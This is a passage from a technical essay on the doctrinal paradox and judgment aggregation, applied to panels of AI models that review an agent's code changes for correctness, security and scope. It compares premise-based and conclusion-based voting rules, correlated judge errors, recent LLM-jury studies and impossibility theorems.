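If a reviewer's answers to the two premises are independent and r is above one half, the boundary lies where r² = 0.5, or r ≈ 0.707. Suppose a model calls a particular change correct in 65% of runs and, independently, secure in 65%. It accepts both premises in only 42% of runs. With 101 runs, the chance that both premises pass but the vote on deployment fails is about 94%.

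List shows that when all k premises on a checklist are true, large panels avoid the paradox only if reviewers are right on each premise more often than the k-th root of one half. That threshold is 79% for three premises, 87% for five and 93% for ten. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time on each of ten premises accepts a sound change only about 35% of the time. With enough such reviewers, every item passes while most of the panel votes to refuse the change.

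List found that Condorcet's voting paradox, a cycle of majority preferences, becomes extremely rare in large electorates if voters are even slightly more likely to favour the right option than any other. The doctrinal paradox, by contrast, can become almost certain under a similarly modest assumption about competence. He also cites a study of three related environmental proposals on the California ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of those sampled had voted for that combination. This wasn't a doctrinal paradox, since no further decision depended on the three results, but it would have become one if the state had also required a majority for the combination.

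List's theorems leave the borderline cases open, including the one in which all sets of answers are equally likely. Liu and Xia settled these cases and also allowed reviewers to differ. In their "semi-random" model, an imagined adversary chooses each reviewer's tendency from a fixed menu, trying to make the paradox either as likely or as unlikely as possible. Each tendency assigns a probability to every possible set of answers, with at least some minimum probability for every consistent set. Each reviewer then answers at random according to their tendency, independently of the others.

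Their theorem covers any number of premises, any logical link between premises and verdict, and any fixed voting thresholds. As the panel grows, the likelihood of a paradox either is exactly zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the panel's size, or stays above some constant. The square-root case arises when the verdict depends on only one premise and the two votes can clash only because the rule breaks ties differently in each.

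A two-premise checklist decided by simple majorities usually falls under the exponential or the constant case. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, the adversary can choose only between reviewers who accept both premises 64% of the time and reviewers who do so 70% of the time. Any mixture of them mostly supports the verdict, so the likelihood of the paradox shrinks exponentially. In another example, the likelihood doesn't vanish under any mixture, even if the adversary tries to prevent the paradox. The borderline case with equal probabilities also falls under the constant case.

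The model lets reviewers have similar tendencies, but their random errors around those tendencies must be independent, so it doesn't cover the reviewers in the copying example. A likelihood of conflict that approaches zero in Liu and Xia's model also doesn't guarantee that the reviewers are right.

### Which rule is more often right

In the earlier example, three independent reviewers judge two premises, and each reviewer is right about each premise 80% of the time, whether the premise is true or false. A majority of the reviewers is then right about a given premise 89.6% of the time.

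If both premises are true, the premise-based rule approves with probability 0.896², or 80%. A single reviewer accepts both premises with probability 0.64, and a majority of three does so with probability 3 × 0.64² − 2 × 0.64³, or 70%. If one premise is false, the premise-based rule wrongly approves when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.896 × 0.104, or about 9%. A single reviewer wrongly approves with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and a majority of three does so about 7% of the time.

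| The change | Premise-based rule right | Conclusion-based rule right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and secure | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One premise false | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Both premises false | 98.9% | 99.5% |

The premise-based rule approves more good changes than the conclusion-based rule, but it also approves more bad ones. Which rule makes fewer mistakes overall depends on the share of changes that are good.

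Since the rules differ only when the paradox occurs, it is enough to compare them there. In the paradox, each premise passes 2–1, which counts as a single acceptance once the opposing votes cancel out. If a share q of all changes meet a given premise, the probability that this change meets it is

0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)).

If the premises hold independently, the probability that both hold is the square of the probability that each one does. At q = 0.5, each premise is 80% likely to hold, so approval is right in 64% of the cases where the rules disagree. At q = 0.3, approval is right in only 40% of these cases, so the conclusion-based rule does better. The two rules are equally accurate when q is about 0.38, where only 14% of changes are sound. For an agent that usually writes good code, q is well above 0.38, so approval is more often right when the rules disagree.

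The harm each mistake does matters more. If a wrong approval does nine times the harm of a wrong refusal, as assumed earlier, the threshold is 90%, and the company should follow the premise-based rule in a paradox only if each premise holds in at least 82% of changes. At q = 0.5, the premise-based rule is better only if a wrong approval does less than about 1.8 times the harm of a wrong refusal.

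Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, compared the rules when a wrong approval is one and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal, and when it is twice as bad. They assumed eleven reviewers, each right 70% of the time, and q = 0.7. The premise-based rule still did best in both cases, and they concluded that reviewers' verdicts need no extra weight even when wrong approvals are significantly worse. But twice as bad is a modest ratio for software that attackers might exploit. Under the same assumptions, the conclusion-based rule becomes better than the premise-based one once a wrong approval is about seven and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal.

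Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, gave equal weight to the share of unsound cases a rule approves and the share of sound cases it refuses. They found that the premise-based rule was better for every odd panel and every level of accuracy above one half. This is compatible with results that favour the conclusion-based rule because, if the two errors are equally bad, equal weights amount to assuming that half of all changes are sound. At q = 0.5, only a quarter are sound, and three reviewers need to be right more than 71% of the time for the premise-based rule to be better. Alabert and Farré also found that either rule can be best when the weights are unequal.

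A proposed compromise can also approve a case that the conclusion-based rule refuses. It approves when the reviewers who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first and also outnumber those who reject the second. Suppose three of seven reviewers accept both premises, two reject only correctness, and two reject only security. The conclusion-based rule refuses by four to three, but the compromise approves because three reviewers accept both premises and only two reject each one. With three or five reviewers, the compromise always gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based rule.

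### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is also the best-known argument for adding reviewers. If an odd number of people, at least three, independently answer a single yes-or-no question, and each has the same probability above one half of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the number of people grows, that likelihood approaches certainty. If each person is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 90% of the time, and in a group of eleven about 99%.

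By the same theorem, if each person is right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Reviewers can be this unreliable on the verdict even when they are good at judging the premises. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time on each of two premises accepts a sound change only 49% of the time. Adding such reviewers makes the premise-based rule more accurate, but makes the conclusion-based rule more likely to reject a sound change.

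Hartmann and colleagues show that, in large panels, the premise-based rule is almost always right once individual accuracy exceeds 50%. With two premises, the threshold is 70.7% for the conclusion-based rule and 61.8% for an intermediate rule that gives the vote on the verdict as much weight as the vote on each premise. When individual accuracy is below 70.7%, a large panel using the conclusion-based rule refuses nearly every change. At q = 0.5 it is still right 75% of the time, because three quarters of the changes should be refused.

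Hartmann and colleagues found that the premise-based rule approved too readily for small panels of weak reviewers, because a premise can easily win a majority by chance. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, reached the same conclusion with the example of a university department deciding whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires good teaching and good research. The conclusion-based rule does best when voters are few and not very competent, and few candidates meet the standard. A pipeline with three mediocre models and an unreliable agent meets all these conditions.

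### Right for the right reasons

When B is right about the input field and H is wrong about the dates, the conclusion-based rule blocks the insecure change only because H's mistaken objection adds a second vote to B's valid one. The rule is better at stopping bad changes because it counts every vote to refuse, whatever the reason.

Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish being right from being right for the right reasons. The premise-based rule is right for the right reasons if a majority judges the first premise correctly and a majority, possibly made up of different people, judges the second correctly. The conclusion-based rule requires a single majority whose members each judge both premises correctly. Any such majority also meets the premise-based rule's condition, but that condition can be met without one, so the premise-based rule is never worse by this standard.

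If three reviewers each judge each premise correctly 80% of the time, the premise-based rule is right for the right reasons in 80% of cases and the conclusion-based rule in 70%, whichever premises are true. When one premise is false, the conclusion-based rule is right in 93% of cases, but this includes about 23% of cases in which it correctly refuses even though at least two of the three reviewers misjudged a premise.

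Whether this matters depends on how the company uses the result. If it only needs to keep bad code off its servers, a lucky refusal is as useful as any other. If it sends the reviewers' objections back to the agent, H's objection may lead the agent to rewrite date handling that already worked. Bovens and Rabinowicz similarly concede that the choice of rule depends on what knowledge requires. Voting on premises is favoured if knowledge requires a true belief based on good reasons, but the conclusion-based rule is sometimes better if a true belief reached by a reliable method is enough, because it is sometimes the more reliable rule.

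Bovens and Rabinowicz also call the premise-based rule unstable, because its answer can change if the group votes on the reasons for a premise instead of the premise itself. Splitting a checklist item can change the answer in much the same way.

Later work mostly favours voting on premises. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised Bovens and Rabinowicz's model and found that, under some reasonable constraints, a premise-based procedure tracks the truth better than any other. They add that this procedure isn't always easy to put into practice.

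### Shared and misleading evidence

All these comparisons assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Dietrich and List examine how much of the jury theorem holds without that assumption. Their results concern the median, which for yes-or-no questions is the majority answer.

They begin with an idealised case in which the reviewers' judgments are independent once the true answers are fixed, all reviewers have the same probabilities of giving each answer, and each reviewer is more likely than not to be right on any given question. Their Theorem 4 shows that as the panel grows, the majority's accuracy on each question never falls, and it approaches 100%. Because the true answers are consistent, the probability of a contradiction approaches zero.

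This is compatible with List's result that the paradox can become almost certain, because Theorem 4 applies only when reviewers are competent on every question, including the verdict. Reviewers who are right 65% of the time on each of two premises fail this condition when the change is sound, because they accept both premises only 42% of the time.

Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 very unrealistic. Differences in ability are a minor problem, since it is enough for the average reviewer to be competent. Shared influences are a more serious problem, because reviewers may have talked to each other or relied on the same evidence, which may be misleading.

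Theorem 5 deals with this by treating such influences as part of the situation. Suppose all reviewers read a code comment that wrongly says the server filters its input. Given the comment, their remaining errors may well be independent, but most of the reviewers will probably be wrong about security. The theorem therefore requires only that reviewers tend to be competent across situations. For example, situations in which each reviewer is right with probability 0.8 must be at least as common as those in which each is right with probability 0.2, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities that sum to 1.

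Under this weaker condition, larger panels are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches 100% only if misleading situations never occur. Suppose one change in ten contains a misleading comment, and reviewers are right about security 20% of the time on those changes and 80% of the time on the rest.

| Reviewers | Majority right about security |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
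| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 11 | 89% |
| Upper limit | 90% |

On the misleading changes, adding reviewers makes the result worse. One reviewer notices the fault 20% of the time, but a majority of eleven notices it only about 1% of the time. If such a change is also correct, each reviewer accepts each premise, correctness and security, with probability 0.8, which is above List's boundary of 0.707. A large panel will therefore almost always pass both premises and vote to deploy, and the two rules will agree on approving an insecure change. A reviewer who tries the attack on a test server could change that outcome, but another hundred who read the same comment are unlikely to.

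## What tests of model panels show

The rates in the last section come from formulas. Measured rates would be more useful to a company, but no published study appears to have measured how often panels of AI models produce the doctrinal paradox. Detecting the paradox requires votes on both the premises and the verdict, and most experiments record only one or the other. Several recent experiments do measure factors that affect how often it occurs.

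### Counting support for each step

The closest experiment combines models' written reasoning. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,619 questions about law, science, medicine, short narratives and logic. Each model wrote three solutions to each question without seeing the others' work. This produced twelve "traces" per question, each a step-by-step argument ending in an answer.

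Another model split every trace into single steps and recorded which steps supported which. To find steps that several traces shared, the method turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped the steps whose numbers were close, and had a model check that all the steps in a group made the same claim. It kept a claim separate from its negation, and a general rule separate from its application to a case. It then merged the twelve arguments into one graph.

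A step that only restates a fact from the question weighs α, the share of traces that state it. Any other step c weighs

W(c) = α(c) × (average weight of the premises in its best-supported set).

Traces may reach the same step from different sets of premises, and only the set with the highest average counts toward the step's weight. If 8 of 12 traces state a step, and its two sets of premises average 0.5 and 0.3, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The method selects the answer with the highest weight.

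Reasoning Consensus was right 69.4% of the time, against 69.0% for a majority vote over the same traces, and it used 4.1 times as much text. Two methods that let the models read each other's solutions scored 69.5% and 70.3%. Parulekar and colleagues ran everything three times, for a total of 4,857 question-run pairs. Reasoning Consensus corrected 110 answers that majority voting got wrong, but gave wrong answers in 91 cases that majority voting got right.

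Tied votes probably account for all of that small gain. About 5.3% of the votes were tied, and in those the method was right 8.6 percentage points more often than a random choice between the tied answers. That is roughly 22 extra correct answers, compared with a net gain of 19 across all votes. In one tie on a tax question, both sides started from the same facts, but the losing side miscalculated 28% of $33,217, a step that appeared in only two traces.

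Results also varied by subject. On law, science and medicine the method corrected 58 errors and introduced 33, but on the narratives and logic puzzles it corrected 52 and introduced 58. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that correct solutions to expert questions tend to cite the same facts and rules, whereas a narrative can support several good arguments that share few steps. They found that the best-supported argument for an answer and another argument for the same answer typically had only 29% of their steps in common, a difference that a count of final answers would not show.

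The graphs may help human readers more than they improve the vote. Eighteen student volunteers each studied six explanations, some as merged graphs, some as twelve separate traces with a vote count, and some as debate transcripts. They had to find the central step behind the majority's answer and the step where the two sides diverged. Their accuracy was about the same in each format (82%, 82% and 79%), but the median time per question was 3.4 minutes with graphs, 5.1 with traces and 4.4 with transcripts. Fourteen of the eighteen preferred the graphs. The study did not test whether readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as an approver must.

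### Why this is only a relative of the premise-based rule

Reasoning Consensus gives reviewers' opinions of the verdict a lot of influence, while the premise-based rule ignores them. An answer's weight includes the share of traces that reached it, and that share counts twice if the traces' concluding steps merge, because the graph stores the conclusion and the final answer separately. An answer that no trace reached has no weight. Reasoning Consensus therefore could not deploy the change in the case with three objections, where every reviewer would block it but the premise-based rule deploys it.

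The two methods can also give different results for the original paradox. Suppose A, B and H each write one trace. To keep the sums short, this example leaves out scope, treats each judgment on a premise as a basic fact, and merges the two refusals into one concluding step.

| | Deploy | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Best-supported premises | correct (2/3) and secure (2/3) | insecure (1/3) |
| Weight of the conclusion | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 |
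| Weight of the answer | 1/3 × 2/9 ≈ 0.07 | 2/3 × 2/9 ≈ 0.15 |

Refusal wins, as it does under the conclusion-based rule.

Averaging is another departure, because it lets strong premises make up for a weak one, as a weighted rubric score does. If only four traces state a step, the models that produced the other eight may have rejected it, taken it for granted or never considered it. The traces don't include a yes or no from every model on a shared list of premises, so they can't show how often the paradox occurs. Merging also adds some error, since the volunteers agreed with only 83% of the merges they checked, and a wrong merge makes two models appear to agree on a premise.

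*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that does not add up support. It arranges reasoning traces in a tree that branches wherever they diverge, and a model compares the evidence at each fork. Across four systems of small models, this was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the method recovered the right answer 65% of the time on one set of school mathematics problems and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. Every path through the tree is one that some model took, so the method normally can't combine premises that no single model held together. Its main weakness is that the model comparing the evidence can make a mistake and discard the correct path.

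### Judges who are outvoted

In the first table, B loses the vote on security and H loses it on correctness. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured the damage such losses do on a single question. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini checked claims against supplied evidence. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but made a reservation for lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

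The dataset labels 150 of the claims as having conflicting evidence, and the majority took a side on 28 of them. All three votes are known for 27 of these errors. The judges were unanimous in 14, and in the other 13 a judge who had declined to take a side was outvoted two to one. Almost half of these errors therefore arose in the vote, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be between 31% and 66%. Xu planned an independent check of the dataset's labels but did not complete it.

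When one judge's "conflicting" vote was enough to label a claim conflicting, these errors fell from 18.7% to 10.0% of the conflicting claims. However, accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence also fell, from 78% to 67%, because a single mistaken judge could block a correct answer.

None of these errors is a doctrinal paradox, since the judges voted on one question with four possible answers. But the question divides naturally into two premises, that the evidence contains real support for the claim and that it contains real opposition. The evidence conflicts if and only if both are true. If two judges answer "refutes" because they see no real support, the third judge is also outvoted two to one on the support premise. Voting on premises would help only if the judges' answers on the premises differed from what their verdicts imply.

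Some models take a side on a claim even though they can recognise evidence on both sides. Xu gave four newer models the same task individually, then asked each in a fresh session whether the evidence both supported and opposed the claim, with a quotation for each side. Two models passed validity checks that Xu had set in advance. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, GPT-5.6 Terra reported two sides only 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 12%. The second question draws attention to opposing evidence, so it may have prompted a judgment that the model did not make the first time. In another test, however, GPT-5.6 Terra listed the evidence for and against each claim before answering. It took a side on a conflicting claim 27 times, and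 in 18 of those cases its list included evidence for the other side.

Judgment aggregation theory usually assumes that every reviewer is consistent. If models are not, the premise-based and conclusion-based rules can give different verdicts even when the reviewers agree on everything. Suppose A, B and H all find real support and real opposition, but all answer "refutes". The premise-based rule returns "conflicting" and the conclusion-based rule returns "refutes", both unanimously. Requiring a larger majority would not fix this, because each reviewer's own answers are inconsistent.

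### Majorities on dozens of assertions

Some benchmarks already take a separate majority vote on every premise. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Its harder part has 120 questions from professional work. Experts broke the reference answers into 5,414 assertions, about 45 per question. A typical one is that a company can record a deferred tax asset only if it will probably have future taxable profits to use it against. For each assertion, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on whether a system's answer makes it, and the majority decides.

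Pairs of judges agreed on 78% to 89% of assertions. Most disagreements involved Gemini, the strictest judge, so GPT and Claude were presumably the pair that disagreed on only 11%. Whenever those two disagreed, Gemini agreed with one and the other was outvoted, so Claude was outvoted on at most 11% of assertions. Gemini and Claude disagreed on 22%, and one of them was outvoted each time, so Gemini was outvoted on at least 11%. On a question with 45 assertions, Gemini would be outvoted about five times or more, and GPT and Claude about five times between them. The final set of marks therefore probably often differs from every judge's own.

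Judging each assertion separately does no harm in a benchmark that only reports the share of assertions met. The best system in its default mode met 59.3%, and repeated grading gave a standard deviation below 0.2 percentage points. But if a company required all 45 assertions to hold, three judges voting by simple majority on each assertion could pass an answer that every one of them would fail. Shaik and colleagues' scoring doesn't include each judge's verdict on the whole answer, so it can't show how often this would happen.

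### How much the judges' mistakes overlap

The copying model in the last section showed that shared mistakes can make conflicts rarer and wrong verdicts more common, and measurements suggest that models share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another and similar questions. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

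n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, so nine are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have reached.

The judges on a panel will also tend to make mistakes together if they all struggle with the same cases, even if none of them influences another. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had models and people sort sentences into four levels of plausibility. A goalie catching a soccer ball is clearly plausible, a referee doing so is somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible, and a ballerina clearly implausible. The models had the most trouble with sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible, and the human raters also disagreed most about these. The best model was right about only 57% of the somewhat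 implausible sentences.

A panel can do worse than its best member even when the members' errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right only 87% of the time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule for independent judges on a yes-or-no question weights each vote by ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the judge's accuracy. The strong judge gets a weight of 2.20 and each weak one 0.85, so the strong judge outvotes the other two combined. The rule treats each question separately, so it does not ensure that the answers to linked questions are consistent.

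*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also compared juries with their members. On seven sets of graded answers, no jury that took the median mark was reliably better than the best single judge. On 82 of 83 questions that a specialised grading model had answered confidently but wrongly, the median answer of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the official labels may themselves be mistaken, since agreement between four models is weak evidence that a label is wrong as well as weak evidence that the models share an error.

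How often models make the same mistake depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often a whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer. The rate was close to zero in competition mathematics, where wrong answers varied, but 3% on graduate-level science questions, where separately trained models shared misconceptions. When the whole panel makes the same mistake, a consistency check has no disagreement to detect.

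Choosing judges more carefully can help. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that picks a jury for each item. Its scores correlated better with human scores than did those of fixed juries or the best single judge. The best single judge changed from task to task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, but among the weakest at judging whether it was complete. *Autorubric* found that a grader's accuracy also varied between faults in the same rubric, with the grader catching 70% of cases of brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity.

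Differences like these also affect how often the paradox occurs. If reviewers accept the first premise with probability r and the second with probability s, all independently, the earlier formula becomes

6r²s²(1 − r)(1 − s).

The paradox occurs in 4.0% of cases when r is 0.95 and s is 0.65, but in 9.8% when both are 0.8, even though r and s average 0.8 either way. Averaging over criteria can therefore mislead, as can averaging over easy and hard changes.

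### Grading the parts and grading the whole

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, and the researchers who screen studies for it face a decision much like the software company's. They read thousands of titles and abstracts, and typically include a study only if it meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use a model for screening. In the first, the model judges each criterion and also gives an overall decision, which may contradict those judgments, for example if the model writes the decision first. In the second, the model judges only the criteria, and the researchers combine its judgments by a rule. They can relax the rule if missing a relevant study would be worse than reading an irrelevant one.

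Medical reviews collect judgments on both individual criteria and final inclusion, but rarely from several models at once. For *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, one model screened 1,888 records against three criteria: whether the study used AI or data science, whether it took place in an emergency department, and whether it concerned outcomes such as crowding or length of stay. The model also gave a final decision on each record, which counted as relevant only if it met all three criteria. In *Safety and Efficacy of Vaccination During Lactation*, a model scored each criterion from 1 to 10 and then chose inclusion, exclusion or "maybe", and a person checked every decision. Such judgments could be used to measure how often a single model contradicts itself, but testing for a paradox between reviewers requires judgments from more than one reviewer.

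*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* uses several models but relies on their agreement about the whole decision. This is a conclusion-based rule that requires unanimity. If three models exclude a study for three different reasons, they agree completely, and their decisions alone don't show that a majority may have considered each criterion met.

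Research on rubric graders has mostly examined whether separate or overall grading is more accurate or informative, not whether the two agree. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes an early system, LLM-Rubric, that learns how individual human raters turn their views on separate criteria into an overall judgment. Such a system could have data on both the criteria and the overall mark, but its raters have no fixed rule linking the two, so giving a mediocre mark to an answer they like in every part doesn't count as a contradiction.

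### The data a direct test needs

A direct test for incoherent collective judgments needs a fixed policy and every reviewer's answer on each premise and on the verdict. Researchers should ask for the verdict separately, even though the policy and a reviewer's premise answers imply one, because reviewers may contradict themselves.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer's verdict with that reviewer's own premises | How often reviewers are inconsistent |
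| Majority verdict with the verdict implied by majorities on the premises | How often the two rules disagree |
| The pipeline's verdict with every reviewer's verdict | How often a verdict is unendorsed |
| Each rule's verdict with the known truth | Which rule makes fewer mistakes, and of which kind |

The second comparison should be made twice, once for all cases and once for only the cases where every reviewer was consistent. Only clashes in the consistent cases are doctrinal paradoxes in the original sense.

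The way researchers ask the questions could change the result. A model may deduce its verdict from answers it has already given on the premises, or fit those answers to a verdict it has already given. Researchers should therefore put the premises and the verdict to fresh copies of the model in separate sessions, and repeat some questions to measure how much its answers vary by chance. Reviewers should answer before any discussion. The cases should include changes with known faults, some difficult enough to divide the panel.

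Estimating the rate of a rare event takes many cases. If a test of a thousand cases found 13 unendorsed verdicts, the number expected in the earlier example, the true rate could still be anywhere from roughly 0.8% to 2.2%. A first test could use study screening, which would require few resources. Three models could each judge the 1,888 emergency-department records on the three criteria and, separately, on relevance. Human screeners could do the same for a sample of the records.

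## Rules that keep the output consistent, and what each gives up

Even if conflicts between reviewers are rare, a pipeline needs a rule for handling them. The ideal rule would follow the reviewers on every question and never produce a contradiction. The first table proves that no rule can do this if it accepts or rejects each finding based only on how many reviewers support it.

### Findings that stand or fall together

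A, B and H all agreed on scope in that table, so we can leave it out. A rated the change correct and secure, B rated it correct but insecure, and H rated it secure but incorrect.

| Finding | Supporters |
|---|---|
| The change is correct | A and B |
| The change is secure | A and H |
| The change is not both correct and secure | B and H |

Suppose the rule applies the same standard to every finding, based only on the number of supporters. Each of these findings has two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept their opposites, because the rule requires an answer to every question. The group then holds that the change is incorrect, insecure, and both correct and secure, which is also a contradiction.

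The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires all three reviewers to agree. Larger panels have the same problem. For an odd-sized panel, we can add reviewers to the original three in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each finding, so the three totals stay equal. On an even-sized panel, half the members may think the change is both correct and secure while the other half disagree. The two opposite findings then have equal support, and the rule must accept both or neither.

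List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, turned this argument into the first general theorem on the subject. They require a rule to work for every combination of complete and consistent answers, and its output to be complete, consistent and include everything that follows from it. The rule must also satisfy anonymity, which means that it makes no difference which reviewer gave which answers. Finally, it must satisfy systematicity, which means that the group's answer to each question depends only on the reviewers' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. No rule meets all these conditions if the reviewers must judge two separate propositions and whether both are true.

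Systematicity is the easiest of these conditions to doubt. List and Pettit call it more controversial than the others, and Mongin thinks its only merit is technical convenience. A company may well want to treat security more strictly than scope. Giving up anonymity instead doesn't help much. Mongin reports that Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved that systematicity leads to an impossibility even if the rule may give some reviewers more influence than others, as long as no single reviewer dictates every answer.

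### The six conditions of the newer theorem

The first theorem in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper uses six conditions. It covers numbers as well as yes-or-no answers, and it doesn't require the same standard for every question.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every combination of consistent answers from the reviewers. |
| Collective rationality | The group's answers are complete and consistent. |
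| Anonymity | It makes no difference which reviewer gave which answers. |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the panel splits into two camps, each with its own full set of answers, and one camp wins, that camp would also win if the two exchanged answers. |
| Issuewise independence | The group's answer to a question depends only on the reviewers' answers to that question. |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If one more reviewer adopts all the group's answers, those answers stay the same. |

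Dietrich and List prove that no rule meets all six when the problem is "non-simple", meaning that it allows a minimally inconsistent set of three or more answers. The same feature makes majority voting unsafe.

Pairwise neutrality excludes the veto rule, which meets every other condition. Under this rule, a premise passes only if all three reviewers accept it, and otherwise counts as failed. The company then deploys exactly when all three reviewers would deploy, so the output is always complete and consistent. If A and B reject a change as insecure and H would deploy it, the company follows A and B. But if they exchange answers, so that only H rejects the change, the company follows H.

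A company that fears bad deployments more than delays might accept this bias towards refusal, but it can block most sound changes. If three independent reviewers are each right about each premise 80% of the time, a sound change with three premises passes only 13% of the time, compared with 72% under majority votes on each premise.

Dietrich and List regard the first four conditions in the table as hard to give up, but they think independence and monotonicity are more open to question. For instance, it is not obvious why a panel's estimate of GDP should ignore its members' views on productivity and employment. The main argument for keeping these two conditions is that reviewers can gain by misreporting under a rule without them, as when H falsely called a change insecure.

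### Why most pipelines pose non-simple problems

The company's checklist is non-simple because "correct", "secure", "in scope" and "do not deploy" can't all hold, but any three can. Problems are often non-simple too when one quantity depends on two or more others, as when a risk score multiplies the likelihood of an attack by the damage it would do. A limit can also make a problem non-simple. If the company lets at most two of three waiting changes go live on the same night, it can approve any two but not all three.

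Rules that connect only two answers at a time are safe, as before, but they can only block a change. A pipeline that turns several findings into a verdict usually also needs a rule that sets when several conditions together are enough to approve a change.

More cautious wording, such as saying that a change must be secure or that it may be, doesn't guarantee that reviewers avoid the impossibility. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, study statements built from a single fact by repeating "necessarily" and "possibly". They find that under some arrangements of possible situations, these statements constrain one another so tightly that any rule that respects unanimity and treats each claim and its denial alike must copy one fixed person.

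A company has to choose what to give up, and the case with three objections is a good test of that choice. A rejects only correctness, B rejects only security and H rejects only scope, so each premise passes 2–1 even though all three reviewers oppose deployment.

### Voting on the premises or on the verdict

The premise-based rule approves the change. It gives up independence, because the votes on deployment do not affect whether the company deploys. In return, the company gets a complete set of findings that support its decision.

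This only works if the premises are logically independent. Suppose the company lists three premises: "the change passes its tests", "a change that passes its tests is correct" and "the change is correct". Majorities could accept the first two and reject the third, making the judgments on the premises themselves inconsistent. List and Pettit also point out that people may disagree about which questions should be premises. An experienced engineer might be more confident that a change is unsafe to deploy than that it has any particular fault, and might infer from this that at least one premise is false.

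The premise-based rule needs very little computation. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, show that it can be much harder for a reviewer to work out how to manipulate the result. In general, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They warn against relying on such results for protection in practice. The difficulty doesn't protect a checklist, because a reviewer who wants to block a change can reject every premise.

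The conclusion-based rule refuses the change 3–0. It prevents manipulation but gives up completeness, since the group has no view on any premise.

The company can still pass on the three objections, as long as it names the reviewer who raised each one. The agent can then check each objection before changing any code. An instruction to "fix the date handling, the input field and the logging module" would misrepresent the panel, because two of the three reviewers disagree with each part of it.

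### Raising the threshold

A supermajority rule accepts a finding only if enough reviewers support it, and leaves a question open when neither answer has enough support. The veto rule instead counts a premise as failed if it lacks enough support. The supermajority rule gives up completeness, but it can treat all questions, and both yes and no answers, the same way.

With three premises, the threshold must be above three quarters. The findings "correct", "secure", "in scope" and "do not deploy" can't all hold. If more than three quarters of the reviewers accepted each one, there would be fewer rejections in total than reviewers, so at least one reviewer would have accepted all four. In general, List shows that the threshold must be above (s − 1)/s, where s is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set.

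An earlier version of this result, in List and Pettit's paper, uses the total number of questions instead of s. The difference matters when a panel handles several checklists at once. If it reviews three changes with four questions each, there are twelve questions in total, and the earlier version requires more than eleven twelfths of the reviewers to agree. List's version requires more than three quarters, because every contradiction can be traced to at most four findings.

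On a panel of three, "more than three quarters" means all three members. In the case with three objections, the only unanimous finding is "do not deploy", so the company refuses the change and leaves all the premises open. In the first table, the reviewers agree unanimously only on scope, so the pipeline reaches no verdict.

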